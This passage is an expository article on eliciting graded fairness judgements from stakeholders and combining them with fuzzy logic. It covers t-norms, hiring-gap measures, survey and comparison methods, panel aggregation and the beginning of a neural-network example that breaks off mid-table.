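# Learning graded fairness judgements from stakeholders' example answers

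## Fairness as a statement that can be partly true

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies whether automated decision systems, such as programs that sort job applications or score borrowers, treat people acceptably. Much of it concerns group fairness, where researchers measure the gap between how a system treats one group, often women or an ethnic minority, and how it treats everyone else. To judge whether the system is fair, someone still has to choose which gap to measure and how large a gap to accept. Those with a stake in the decision, such as banks and the people they turn down for loans, do not always agree on these choices.

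One way to handle the disagreement is to treat "this system is fair" as a statement that can be partly true, and to ask the people the system affects how true each part of the statement is. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, did this with fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 (false) and 1 (true). They also suggested having people rate some example cases and training a model on those ratings to estimate the degree of truth for cases nobody has rated.

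### One hiring gap, measured twice

Suppose a firm runs 200 applications through a screening program. Forty come from women, and the program accepts 12 of them, a rate of 30%. It accepts 64 of the 160 men, or 40%. Two measures are standard for a gap like this. The p-rule, or prule, divides the smaller acceptance rate by the larger:

prule = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Equal treatment gives 1, and a value of 0 means that one group gets nothing. Calders–Verwer disparity, or cv, is the absolute difference of the rates:

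cv = |0.30 − 0.40| = 0.10

On this scale equal treatment gives 0.

Many users allow a gap of up to 20%. The firm fails this test by the ratio, since the women's rate is 25% lower than the men's, but would pass by the difference, which is ten percentage points. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The program rejected 70% of the women and 60% of the men, and the ratio of those rates is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86, which is within the tolerance. If the firm took only 3% of women and 4% of men, the ratio (prule) would stay at 0.75 while the difference (cv) would shrink to 0.01.

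Krasanakis and Papadopoulos trace the 20% figure to guidelines on disparate impact (unequal rates of favourable outcomes) and complain that people have since applied it to problems the guidelines never covered. Their example is disparate mistreatment, where a system makes more mistakes about one group than about another, for instance by giving it a higher false positive rate (the share of people who should get a no but get a yes). Accepting some inequality in hiring rates is no reason to accept the same amount in error rates. They agree that some slack is necessary in practice, because forcing the rates to match exactly can reduce accuracy, but they want an account of what the slack means so that people in a new setting can argue about its size.

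Toolmakers face the same difficulty. MAMMOth's *Fairness Analysis Examples* documents a toolkit from the EU project that helped fund the fuzzy-logic paper. The toolkit's developers supply a default threshold based on consultations with stakeholders and tell users to adjust it for new social or legal contexts.

A second complaint applies to thresholds regardless of where they come from. Gallese, Scantamburlo, Manzoni and colleagues (2025), who describe a fuzzy scoring tool for data sets in *FanFAIR*, object to any rule like "below 90% the data set is unfair", because it turns the trivial difference between 89% and 90% into the difference between unfair and fair. Graded statements avoid this jump, but a definition that contains several of them needs rules for combining them.

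### Three ways to say "and"

Suppose people rate "women fare worse here" as 0.7 true and "this system deals with many women" as 0.4 true. These values can measure how strongly each description fits, and need not be probabilities. How true is it that both statements hold?

Fuzzy logic uses a t-norm, a rule that takes the truth values of X and Y and returns the truth value of "X and Y". The order of the statements must make no difference. Joining X to a fully true statement must leave X's truth value unchanged, joining it to a fully false one must give 0, and raising either input must never lower the result. Many rules meet these conditions, but a theorem by Mostert and Shields shows that every continuous t-norm behaves locally like one of three basic types.

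| Logic | X and Y | X implies Y | not X (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Product | x · y | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y / x | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − x |

For 0.7 and 0.4, "and" comes to 0.4 in Gödel logic, 0.28 in Product logic and 0.1 in Łukasiewicz logic. (In their own table of the logics Krasanakis and Papadopoulos print the Łukasiewicz rule with min in place of max. That is a slip, since it would make two fully true statements jointly false, and their later calculations use max.)

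The rule for "implies" follows from the rule for "and". If X has truth value x and Y has truth value y, the truth value of "X implies Y" is the largest truth value z for which "x and z" is at most y. For x = 0.7 and y = 0.4, Product logic requires 0.7 · z ≤ 0.4, so z is about 0.57. The same values give 0.4 in Gödel logic and 0.7 in Łukasiewicz logic. In all three, the implication is fully true whenever y is at least x.

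In practice, the logics differ in how quickly the truth value of a conjunction falls as more uncertain statements are added. If four statements each have truth value 0.7, their conjunction is still 0.7 in Gödel logic. In Product logic it is 0.24, and adding more such statements would lower it further without it ever reaching zero. In Łukasiewicz logic it is 0.4 after two statements, 0.1 after three and 0 after all four.

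Krasanakis and Papadopoulos turn this into a question for people with no training in logic. Łukasiewicz logic fits if enough doubtful claims together should eventually amount to a falsehood, Gödel logic if a chain of claims should be as strong as its weakest link, and Product logic if some kernel of the original truth should always survive. However, in the worked example in their appendix, imaginary stakeholders care most about preserving a minimum kernel of truth, and the example uses Gödel logic, although the earlier guidance points to Product. Since the same answer can lead even the question's inventors to two different logics, an ordinary panel will need more careful wording, or numerical examples like the one above.

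"Not" can be defined in two ways. Weak negation gives "not X" the value 1 − x, where x is the truth value of X. Strong negation defines "not X" as "X implies something false", so its value comes from the "implies" rule with y set to 0. The two agree in Łukasiewicz logic. In the other two logics, strong negation returns 1 when x is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise, so "not X" is completely false even when X is true only to degree 0.01.

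In exchange, strong negation gives mutual exclusion, because a statement and its strong negation, joined by "and", always come to 0. Weak negation guarantees this only in Łukasiewicz logic. If a statement is at 0.7 and its weak negation at 0.3, their conjunction is 0.21 in Product logic and 0.3 in Gödel logic. That overlap suits a word like "tall", since a person of middling height can be somewhat tall and somewhat not. For "biased", the modeller has to choose whether to allow it.

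### From discrimination to fairness

Before 2024, most fairness definitions written by logicians used statements that could only be true or false, so they couldn't express the size of the gap. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos write theirs in Basic fuzzy Logic (BL), the set of axioms that the Gödel, Product and Łukasiewicz systems share. A definition in BL therefore stays the same whichever of the three systems is later used to calculate how true it is.

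The approach uses two predicates. A predicate is a statement with a gap in it, such as "this outcome discriminates against group S", which is true of some cases and false or partly true of others. E, discrimination, has the truth value e and describes how differently a system treats the groups. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it leaves aside whether the difference is acceptable. S, group membership, has the truth value s and describes to what extent one encounters members of the protected group. Its exact meaning is deliberately left open.

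Between these two and fairness stands imbalance, an implication from group membership to some property; roughly, "if someone belongs to the group, they get the worse deal". Two conditions pin it down. Where there are no group members at all, imbalance counts as fully true, in the way that any "if" holds trivially when nothing satisfies it. Everywhere else imbalance must imply discrimination, which means its truth value cannot exceed e. The rest is short:

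group bias = S and imbalance

fair = not (group bias), with strong negation

With no group members, s and group bias are both 0, whatever the value of imbalance. The definitions also cap group bias at the truth value of "S and E". The two researchers reject the weak version of the negation because a system could then count as fair and biased at once, which would open "artificially easy routes for improving fairness". However, with the negation they keep, any group bias above 0 makes fairness 0 in Gödel and Product logic. They acknowledge this and recommend working with group bias, which stays graded, until the last step.

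The value e can come from people or from a formula. In the formula, two groups are indistinguishable when a property holding for one implies that it holds for the other, and vice versa. Discrimination is the weak negation of indistinguishability. With acceptance as the property and the hiring rates of 0.30 and 0.40, Łukasiewicz logic gives a discrimination value of 0.10, which is cv, and product logic gives 0.25, which is 1 − prule. On this account, choosing between the two standard measures means choosing between two meanings of "and".

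Gödel logic gives 0.70, which is one minus the lower acceptance rate. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos state that formula for all cases, but the Gödel rule for "implies" yields no discrimination when the two rates are exactly equal. Rates of 40% and 40% therefore score 0, while rates of 40% and 39.9% score 0.601. This combination is a poor choice for anyone using fuzzy logic to avoid sudden jumps.

### What the logic settles and what people must supply

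People who agree on the definition, the logic and the input values must accept the same score, because the rest is arithmetic. Any disagreement about the score must therefore come from a disagreement about one of these three, which is the main attraction of the approach. The definitions are a starting point that others are invited to replace, but they do not vary between settings. The choice of logic does vary, as do the meanings and truth values of E and S. Designers can also add a predicate for special conditions, such as an allowance for business necessity, or use the strictest version if they have nothing to add.

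S can be interpreted in several ways. It could be the probability that a person the system handles belongs to the group, which in the hiring example is 40 out of 200, or 0.2. It could also be the group's share of the population, which for women is about half. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also mention an interpretation in which s expresses how far society sets the group apart from everybody else, which can't be determined by counting people.

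For E, there is direct evidence that people outside the field do not converge on one formula. *EARN Fairness* (2024) asked 18 people without prior AI knowledge to choose among fairness metrics for a credit-rating system and found no overall favourite. When asked to agree in three teams of six, they typically compromised by combining several metrics. A trained model might plausibly approximate a combination of metrics that somebody has to work out case by case.

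In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), however, 18 participants produced 47 fairness criteria, and only 15 of these used one of the eight available metrics unchanged. Eight criteria combined existing metrics, and six introduced new measures of outcomes. The remaining 18 concerned procedure, meaning how the system reaches its decisions. A version of E that looks only at acceptance rates cannot take objections to procedure into account, however well its model is trained.

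### The proposal to learn the predicates

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos write only briefly about learning, and most of their paper consists of theorems and logical reinterpretations of existing fairness measures. They offer two ways to obtain the truth values. Stakeholders can negotiate them directly, or they can assess example situations. In the second case, researchers use the answers to train a deep learning system (a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable parameters) or a causal model (a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect). Such models could "learn functions that compute truth values from available data".

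For discrimination, they consider negotiation or learning better than any ready-made formula. They also want to keep a layer of logic above the learned part. If a network were trained to output "fair" or "unfair" directly, nobody could trace a verdict back to separate beliefs about discrimination and group membership, and they hold that responsible AI needs a degree of explainability.

The demonstration is small, with one network fitted to five invented cases with invented ratings. They trained no causal model on ratings and give no guidance on when one would serve better than a network. They leave gathering rigorous input to future work, along with the question of how to extract beliefs from real people at all. They also leave open the minimum number of data points, such as questionnaire respondents, that a model needs. This would depend on the model's complexity, and they note that knowing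 it would help teams to budget. They expect difficulty in collecting ratings too, since numerical ratings may be harder to obtain than discussion. If people will only discuss, a social scientist has to convert what they say into numbers, which introduces a subjective element.

No later paper by either of them seems to have filled these gaps. Their companion paper, *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024), which appeared at about the same time, instead splits existing measures of bias into building blocks, none of which contain opinions, and recombines them systematically. They released the blocks as a software library called FairBench. One combination extends prule from two groups to many by taking the largest relative difference between the positive rates of all the groups, according to FairBench's *Full reports*.

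In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on the European Commission's research database, the MAMMOth team lists quantifying bias under fuzzy logic among its achievements up to April 2024. The project's publication list, CORDIS's *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*, has about thirty items, but no journal version of the fuzzy-logic paper and no sequel on learned predicates. An undated web application, mever-team's *FBL*, implements the framework. Computer scientists enter abstract definitions, and stakeholders, or social scientists working with them, decide what the predicates mean, set their truth values and choose how to combine them, all by hand and without a model.

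The nearest thing to a follow-up is a social research study, *Negotiating AI fairness*, for which Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) interviewed 29 experts, most of them sociologists or computer scientists, collected 171 complete survey answers from people in groups at risk of discrimination, and held six workshops. The survey presented three scenarios. In one, a bank refuses a loan to a divorced man near retirement because the system treats his age as a risk. Example answers could be drawn from this kind of material. The team used it to explore themes, ran only descriptive statistics and did not claim that the respondents were representative. They add that anyone hoping to extract quantitative fairness criteria should improve on this.

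Several social scientists they interviewed also objected that fairness cannot be fully computed, because a system without any group bias can still be unfair if its purpose is unfair. Their example was facial recognition. The two formulas above do not address this objection, because they define "fair" as the absence of group bias, and a panel that rates only gaps between groups cannot object to the system itself. An interviewee who had run workshops on lending described a more practical obstacle, which was that lenders wanted the system to be systematic while clients wanted it to take account of their circumstances. Averaging the two parties' ratings would give a truth value that neither side holds.

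### Fuzzy scores without a panel

Other researchers have applied fuzzy methods to fairness without asking affected people for ratings, and their tools show what the ratings are meant to add. FanFAIR, by Gallese and colleagues, scores a data set's fairness before anyone trains a model on it. It uses six features: balance between the output classes, number of records relative to number of variables, share of outliers, share of missing values, legal and ethical compliance, and overall quality. Software computes the first four. For compliance, the user ticks off five areas of law and ethics, and for quality, an expert enters a figure. FanFAIR then assigns each feature a degree of membership in "high" and in "low", and twelve hand-written rules of the form "if balance is high, then fairness is high" turn these degrees into a score between 0 and 100.

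The score is a weighted average of 0s and 100s, in which each weight is the degree to which a rule applies. Every rule has a single condition, and the "high" and "low" degrees of a feature always add up to 1, so the twelve weights sum to six and the score is the mean of six numbers, one for each feature. An otherwise perfect data set that violated every legal and ethical requirement on the list would still score 83. This equal weighting follows from writing two rules for each feature, not from consulting patients.

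The two trial runs gave scores of 70% for a well-known set of breast cancer records and 65% for a set of voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Gallese and colleagues found no information about consent for the cancer data and assumed that the hospital had handled it. The 195 voice recordings come from only 31 people, a weakness the software cannot detect. The researchers present these runs as demonstrations of the method and make no claim about the actual fairness of either set. FanFAIR does not yet check balance across attributes such as gender or age, so its score, unlike E, does not show how any group fares.

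Fuzzy-rough uncertainty, by contrast, takes its values entirely from the data. A rough set describes a category, such as "accepted applicants", by separating the cases that clearly belong from those on the boundary, where very similar cases had different outcomes. The fuzzy version lets a case lie on the boundary to a degree. To test the influence of a protected feature such as gender, the method removes it and measures how much the boundary changes. If two applicants who differed only in gender got different answers, removing gender makes them indistinguishable and the boundary grows. The more it changes, the more the decisions depended on that feature. The Python package *fairfru* implements this metric, which its developers describe as the extent to which a feature influences the outcome. That influence may be unobjectionable, as when age affects who gets a pension.

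The original measure worked at the level of individuals. Koutsoviti-Koumeri, Napoles Ruiz and Vanhoof (2026), in *Quantifying Group Fairness with Fuzzy-Rough Sets in Pattern Classification Problems*, add up the boundary changes separately for each group and treat the difference between the groups as bias. They tested this on three synthetic data sets and on Adult, a standard collection of US census records. On Adult, their measure showed more disparity between white and black people than between men and women, the reverse of what the baseline measures showed. The choice between these orderings depends on whether one objects more to a feature's influence on borderline decisions or to a gap in outcomes, which can't be settled from the census records.

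## Collecting the example answers

Suppose researchers show a panel (the people whose ratings will train the model) the hiring program described above, which accepted 12 of 40 women and 64 of 160 men. They want a truth value for "this outcome discriminates against women", and they get 0.4. At least four different questions could have produced that number, and the model will learn to predict whatever the question measured.

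### What a rating of 0.4 can mean

A degree of truth describes how well a statement fits once everybody knows the facts, so more measurement wouldn't change it. An answer of 0.4 could be a degree of truth, but it could also be the share of the panel who say yes, the probability that a true-or-false statement is true, or one person's confidence in a verdict.

These numbers can all differ for a single case. Suppose ten people find the hiring gap mild and mark it at 0.4 on a line from "no discrimination" to "total discrimination". When the researchers ask for a yes or no, all ten say no, because they use the word "discriminates" only for larger gaps. Each is 95% sure of that answer. A statistician with no prior opinion about the program would give a probability of about 0.87 that it accepts women at a lower rate in the long run. The probability is not higher because a gap in 40 applications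 could arise by chance.

| Meaning of the number | Question that produces it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth | How far does this outcome discriminate against women, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (totally)? | 0.4 |
| Share of people | Does this outcome discriminate against women, yes or no? | 0 |
| Probability | How likely is it that the program would accept women at a lower rate over many more applications? | 0.87 |
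| Confidence | How sure are you of your yes or no? | 0.95 |

Writers on fuzzy sets have disagreed about what a degree means since Lotfi Zadeh introduced the idea in 1965. Some take it to be the share of speakers who would apply the word, others the closeness of a case to a perfect example, and others a position on a scale built from comparisons. They therefore use different methods to collect answers. In direct rating, a person gives each case a number. In polling, many people say yes or no. In interval estimation, each person names the range of gaps that the word covers, and the researcher counts how many of these ranges include a given gap. In reverse rating, the researcher gives a number and the person picks the case that fits it. This is a good check on direct rating, because someone who rates one firm at 0.4 and later picks a quite different firm as the 0.4 example is not using a stable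 scale.

The reading also affects whether fuzzy logic is the right tool. Suppose 70% of a panel say yes to "women fare worse here" and 40% say yes to "this system deals with many women". The share who say yes to both could be anything from 10% to 40%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. For 0.7 and 0.4, Łukasiewicz logic returns the lower limit and Gödel logic returns the upper one. Product logic returns 0.28, the share to expect if the two opinions are unrelated. If the same people answer yes or no to both questions, a researcher can count how many say yes to both and needs no t-norm. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos combine truth values by rule, so the question in the first row of the table suits their proposal best.

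### How much discrimination, and not whether it is acceptable

One reason to leave acceptability out of E is that the later formula handles group membership and allowances such as business necessity separately. If raters have already made these allowances in their ratings, the formula applies them a second time.

Suppose a rater scores the hiring gap at 0.4, and s is 0.2 because a fifth of the applicants are women. In Product logic, the formula caps group bias at 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. Another rater sees the same gap but answers 0.08, reasoning that the firm deals with few women. The cap then falls to 0.016, although the two raters agree about everything.

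Asking about acceptability would also hide why people disagree. If one person answers 0.1 and another 0.9, they may see different amounts of unequal treatment, or they may see the same amount and tolerate it differently.

This separation is hard to keep in everyday English, because calling something discrimination usually means condemning it. A question such as "how much worse does this program treat women than men?" would probably work better for a panel. The studies below mostly asked people what is fair or what a fair system must do. Their results are useful for choosing question formats and panels, but the answers cannot serve as values of E.

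### Ratings, comparisons and whole sets of outcomes

The simplest format is an absolute rating, one number per case. It gives a truth value directly, and fifty cases need only fifty questions. However, one person's 0.4 may be another's 0.6, and people may shift their own scale as they see more cases. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, consider it difficult, if not impossible, for people to state precisely how similar two individuals are. They consider coarser judgements more natural, such as whether two people are similar for a given task, or how suitable one person is on a Likert scale (a few ordered options, for instance from "not at all" to "very"). Five options can stand for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but the even spacing is the researcher's assumption.

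Comparisons don't require the scale. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people already argue about fairness by comparing cases. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, the former player James Blake wrote that he had said worse and not been penalised. He didn't need to define fairness to make this complaint. For E, stakeholders would compare two outcomes and say in which one women fare worse relative to men.

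However, comparisons give only an order, not distances. If a panel ranks firm A above B and B above C, the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fit the ranking, and so do 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Gödel logic's "and" picks the smaller of its inputs, so it can make some use of an order alone, but Product and Łukasiewicz logic calculate with the values themselves. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, reaching 1,225 for fifty cases.

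Mixing the two formats is a sensible compromise. Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) does this to learn a metric, a measure of how similar two people are for the purpose of a decision. According to Jung and colleagues, Ilvento aims to use only a few numerical questions, which people find hard, and to rely more on comparisons, such as whether applicant A is more like B or more like C. To apply this approach to E, a panel would rate a few outcomes on the scale and then place all the others between them by comparison.

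The third possibility is to show a whole set of decisions. This comes closest to what E describes, because a gap between groups can only be seen across many decisions. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, gave 837 people in the United States a table of ten job applicants. It listed each applicant's race (Black or White), expertise (high or low) and actual hiring result, next to the predictions of two fictional AI models. Participants chose the better model and repeated this twenty times with new tables. To keep the tables readable, the researchers made the models differ on only two randomly chosen applicants and match the actual results on the other eight.

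The choices show which errors people mind more, but not how bad either model is, since a participant can prefer the better of two terrible models. The tables also counted a prediction as correct when it matched the actual hiring decision. If those past decisions were biased, participants had no way to object to them.

### Jung and colleagues' four answers

The fullest worked-out method for turning such answers into something a computer can use comes from Jung and colleagues. They show each stakeholder pairs of individuals, A and B, and offer four answers:

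- A fair system must treat A and B the same.
- A must do at least as well as B.
- B must do at least as well as A.
- The system may treat them differently without any constraint.

Each answer becomes a condition on the classifier, the program that sorts people into a favourable and an unfavourable category. If h(A) is the probability that the classifier gives A the favourable result, then "A must do at least as well as B" means h(A) ≥ h(B), and "the same" means h(A) = h(B). The last answer adds no condition. Stakeholders may contradict one another, and a single person's answers need not follow a consistent rule.

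No useful classifier could satisfy every such condition exactly, so the method has two tolerances. The first, γ (gamma), is the gap allowed within any one pair. If Blake avoids a penalty 80% of the time and Williams 50% of the time, and γ is 0.1, then the gap of 0.3 exceeds the allowance by 0.2. The method multiplies this excess by the share of stakeholders who asked for the condition, so if half of them did, the excess counts as 0.1. The second tolerance, η (eta), limits the average of these weighted excesses over all the pairs shown. The algorithm looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors while staying within both limits.

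The algorithm searches for a classifier by running two opposing programs over many rounds. One raises the penalty on conditions that the current classifier violates, and the other finds the best classifier given those penalties, which ordinary learning software can do. Jung and colleagues prove that the average of these classifiers approaches the best solution. They also prove that, with enough records and enough pairs, both the accuracy and the rate of violations will be about the same for new people from the same population.

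The researchers tested the method on 43 undergraduates, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica had collected these records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. After cleaning, the data covered 5,829 people, 46% of whom were rearrested within two years. Each student compared 50 random pairs of defendants and saw each person's sex, age, race, juvenile offences, prior convictions and charge severity, but not whether the person had been rearrested. The researchers gave the students no guidance on fairness. They also simplified the question to whether the two people should be treated equally, so the study did not test the one-sided answers.

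The students' answers differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Without any fairness conditions, the best classifier was wrong about 32% of the time, and the most demanding sets of answers raised this to 50%, no better than a coin toss. Every step towards meeting some students' conditions increased the error, while others' could be largely met with a slight increase. Part of the difference came from how many pairs a student had marked as equal (the correlation with error was about 0.69, at γ = 0.3). But among students who had marked about 16 pairs, the error rates still ranged over nearly eight percentage points. The number of pairs in which only one of the two people was in fact rearrested predicted the error less well, with a correlation of 0.49, although one might expect such pairs to be the main source of trouble.

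Jung and colleagues then pooled all 1,432 conditions, treating the students as one panel. The classifier could keep its lowest error rate while violating the average condition by roughly 25%. They conclude that about a quarter of the conditions caused all the difficulty. This is possible, but many small violations could produce the same average, because the conditions concern probabilities. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the students were not people whom COMPAS affects, and offer the results as a template for a study with, for example, prison inmates.

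The method's main limitation for learning E is that it learns no separate fairness function. It uses the answers directly to train a classifier for defendants, so it can't be used to measure how discriminatory another court's tool is.

Comparing people also misses wrongs that everyone suffers. Jung and colleagues recall the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit everyone else too. A panel that only compares people would not object to what the police did.

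### Comparing people across groups

Some pairs are hard to compare at all. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of two researchers applying for academic jobs, one in machine learning and one in programming languages, where successful researchers typically have fewer citations. They add that widespread bias may mislead even well-meaning judges when the two people belong to different social groups.

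A fairness graph stores people's judgements as a network in which each point is a person and a line joins two people who are equally deserving. If people are comparable, judges either say directly which pairs are alike or sort individuals into classes, and the method joins everyone within a class. If people are not comparable, judges rank each group separately, and the method joins people who hold the same position in their own group, such as the top tenth of the women and the top tenth of the men.

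The second option makes the judges' work easier, but it assumes that the top tenth of one group deserves the same treatment as the top tenth of the other, whatever their records show. Lahoti and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it may be a good one where past disadvantage has distorted the records. But E is about how one group's treatment compares with the other's, so the researchers have answered the most important question before the panel begins.

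A computer then describes each person with a new set of coordinates. It chooses them to keep two totals small: the squared distances between people with similar records, and the squared distances between people joined in the graph. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the graph counts relative to the records. Any standard classifier can use the new coordinates. New applicants get theirs from their records alone, so nobody has to make fairness judgements about them.

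Only one of the three experiments used human judgements. For a made-up set of university applicants, the researchers generated the answers with a computer model. For the COMPAS data, they ranked defendants by the tool's risk scores. The human answers came from a review website, where current and former residents had rated their neighbourhoods from one to five stars for crime and safety. The researchers averaged these ratings for about 1,500 of some 2,000 communities, and they warn that people tend to think well of where they live.

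The neighbourhood experiment gives a rare indication of how many answers a project needs. With all the ratings, predictions for neighbourhoods joined in the graph agreed 68% of the time. With a tenth of the ratings, they agreed 59% of the time, and 30 to 40% of the ratings were enough to come close to the full result. For the made-up applicants, about 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs were enough for 90% agreement, but a computer gave those answers, and its consistency makes it easier to learn from than a panel.

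### Choosing cases that tell opinions apart

Jung and colleagues drew their pairs at random, which avoids steering people but makes each answer less informative. Two random defendants usually differ in age, record and charge at once, so it is hard to tell why someone answered "not equal".

For E, a few deliberately chosen cases would be more informative. One useful pair is the hiring gap of 30% against 40% and a gap of 3% against 4%. A panel member who rates the two alike is thinking in ratios, and one who rates the second far lower is thinking in differences. Showing the same case once as acceptances and once as rejections would test whether the wording alone changes the rating. The set should also include a case with no gap and one where a group gets nothing, so that the examples cover both ends of the scale. A few cases should be repeated to measure how consistent each person's ratings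 are.

Researchers also have to decide what information to print on each card. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), participants without AI training assessed a credit-rating model that used 20 features of each applicant. Experts working with this data set usually check only age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants chose about six features each on average, and together they chose every feature except the amount of credit. Fifteen of the 26 people in the analysis wanted to check whether the system treated people differently for having a registered telephone. This is a reason to show more than gender and outcome on the cards.

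After matching features to fairness metrics, 10 of the 26 participants revised their priorities, mostly by moving a single feature. Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. Nobody chose demographic parity, which compares the groups' overall acceptance rates and is among the metrics experts use most. Participants set strict limits on unfairness. For example, they allowed an average difference of 3.2% in error rates between foreign and other workers, while experts commonly allow 10% or 20%. When participants designed their own metrics, however, the limits ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

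In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 32 of the 47 criteria were not ready-made metrics, and 17 of the 18 participants produced at least one of these. They did so in sessions of about 95 minutes, with a researcher and a purpose-built tool to help them, so the count may not show that people prefer to define their own criteria. Participants also used the ready-made metrics in unusual ways, applying 13 of the 15 to features that the law does not protect, such as having an unskilled job. One participant redrew the age groups to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25.

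Researchers can still collect ratings of E, but this suggests leaving room for a written comment beside each rating, so that they can learn what the ratings don't measure.

### Choosing the panel

The respondents should include people the system affects, but a large sample does not guarantee this. Of the 837 online workers who answered Yokota and Nakao's questions about Black and White job applicants, 89% were White and 3.1%, or about 26 people, were African American. Two thirds were men, and all had jobs. The researchers had started with 1,100 respondents and removed 189 for failing attention checks and 74 for other reasons, such as contradictory answers.

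Gibin and colleagues reached people through organisations that work with migrants, ethnic minorities, women at risk of social exclusion and other groups, and translated their survey from English into Spanish, Catalan, Greek and Russian. They received 171 complete answers and 58 incomplete ones, and 87% of respondents reported at least some knowledge of AI. Their workshops, with between 4 and 20 people each, began with a short training session that included real examples of AI systems reproducing discrimination. Newcomers need some introduction, but examples like these could raise the ratings they give afterwards, so a project that collects numerical ratings should at least show every participant the same examples.

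Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to see a system as fairer when it had decided in their favour, so they did not tell participants whether the model would rate them a good or bad credit risk. That works for volunteers in an imagined scenario, but someone whose bank has just refused them a loan already knows the outcome. Excluding such people would remove those with the most direct experience. It seems better to record each person's own outcome and check whether approved and rejected applicants rate the same cases differently. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, most participants tried to take other people's point of view, but five reasoned from their own disadvantages, including one who blamed an earlier rejection on being an immigrant.

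Researchers can also narrow a panel after recruiting it. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but excluded four because they judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about a person's ability to repay, not by its outcomes. The exclusion suited a study of outcomes, but in a project that trains a model, it would remove a whole view of fairness before training began. A later section discusses how an unbalanced panel affects the result.

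### When the answers disagree

Some disagreement is only noise, and the repeated cases help to measure it. If different people's ratings of a case vary no more than one person's ratings of it a week apart, averaging the ratings is harmless and makes them more precise.

When panel members really disagree, averaging their ratings can change the verdict. Suppose half the panel rates a gap at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, and s is 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, "S and E" comes to 0 for the first half and 0.3 for the second. Averaging these two results gives 0.15. But if the researchers average the ratings first, they get 0.5, and the formula returns 0. The system then counts as entirely free of group bias, even though half the panel sees a considerable amount. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate, because a more extreme answer moves the average further, whereas it barely moves the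 median (the middle rating).

It is therefore safer to keep the whole distribution by having the model predict how many people would give each rating and then running the formula on each rating in turn. Jung and colleagues' weights are a simple version of this, since a condition that 70% of stakeholders ask for counts for more than one that 50% ask for, but both still count. The drawback is that the result is a spread of scores, which somebody still has to turn into a decision.

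Fitting a separate model to each person preserves even more information, including who disagrees with whom. Yokota and Nakao did this with a utility function, which scores each AI model as a weighted sum of seven measures of accuracy and fairness, with different weights for each person. The more one model outscores the other, the more likely the person is to choose it. The researchers estimated the weights that best explained each participant's choices, then sorted the participants into five clusters with similar weights. These clusters show divisions that do not follow familiar lines such as employer and employee. But each person's weights must be rough, because all seven are estimated from only twenty choices between two options, and several of the measures rise and fall together. Asking more questions would help but might tire people.

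The remaining option is to let panel members talk to each other. In *EARN Fairness*, the researchers interviewed participants separately, then deliberately put people with different preferences into the same team. The two main competing metrics were conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Conditional statistical parity compares acceptance rates between groups among people who are alike in relevant respects, such as savings. Counterfactual fairness measures whether a person's result would change if only their age, gender or foreign-worker status were different.

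One team voted to narrow the options, split three to three, and settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. A second team insisted that everyone agree. Its members explained their choices in turn, but nobody changed their mind, so they combined metrics. The third team held a debate that two people dominated, and put counterfactual fairness first.

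The researchers also scored the private rankings, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points. Consistency, which requires similar people to get similar results, came second with 23, ahead of counterfactual fairness with 21. Yet all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, and only one kept consistency. Discussion may have improved the choice, as one participant said consistency was too complicated to explain to others, or it may have favoured whoever argued best. Gibin and colleagues argue that negotiation between experts and lay people can work only if the balance of power between them changes, and what happened in the third team suggests that power matters among lay people too.

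A panel could guard against this by rating the cases privately before and after the discussion, with the researchers keeping both sets of answers. This would take too long for hundreds of cases, since the EARN participants needed an hour alone and an hour together to agree on a choice of metrics for one credit model. Discussion is therefore best saved for the few cases on which the initial ratings differ most.

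## Fitting a neural network to the answers

A panel can rate perhaps a few dozen cases, but the discrimination predicate E needs a truth value for every case that comes up later. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos use a small neural network to supply these values in their demonstration with five invented cases.

### The five-case example

In the example, stakeholders rate short lists of hiring decisions from 0 to 1 for race discrimination. They can't agree on a definition of discrimination, so the team picks two measures that loosely follow their concerns: 1 − prule, which comes from the ratio of the acceptance rates, and cv, the difference between those rates. The network takes these two numbers and returns a truth value. The stakeholders then say whether they accept any difference between this value and their own rating.

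| Case | 1 − prule | cv | Network's output | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | no difference |
| 2 | 100% | 20% | 40% | no difference |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 19% | yes |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no difference |
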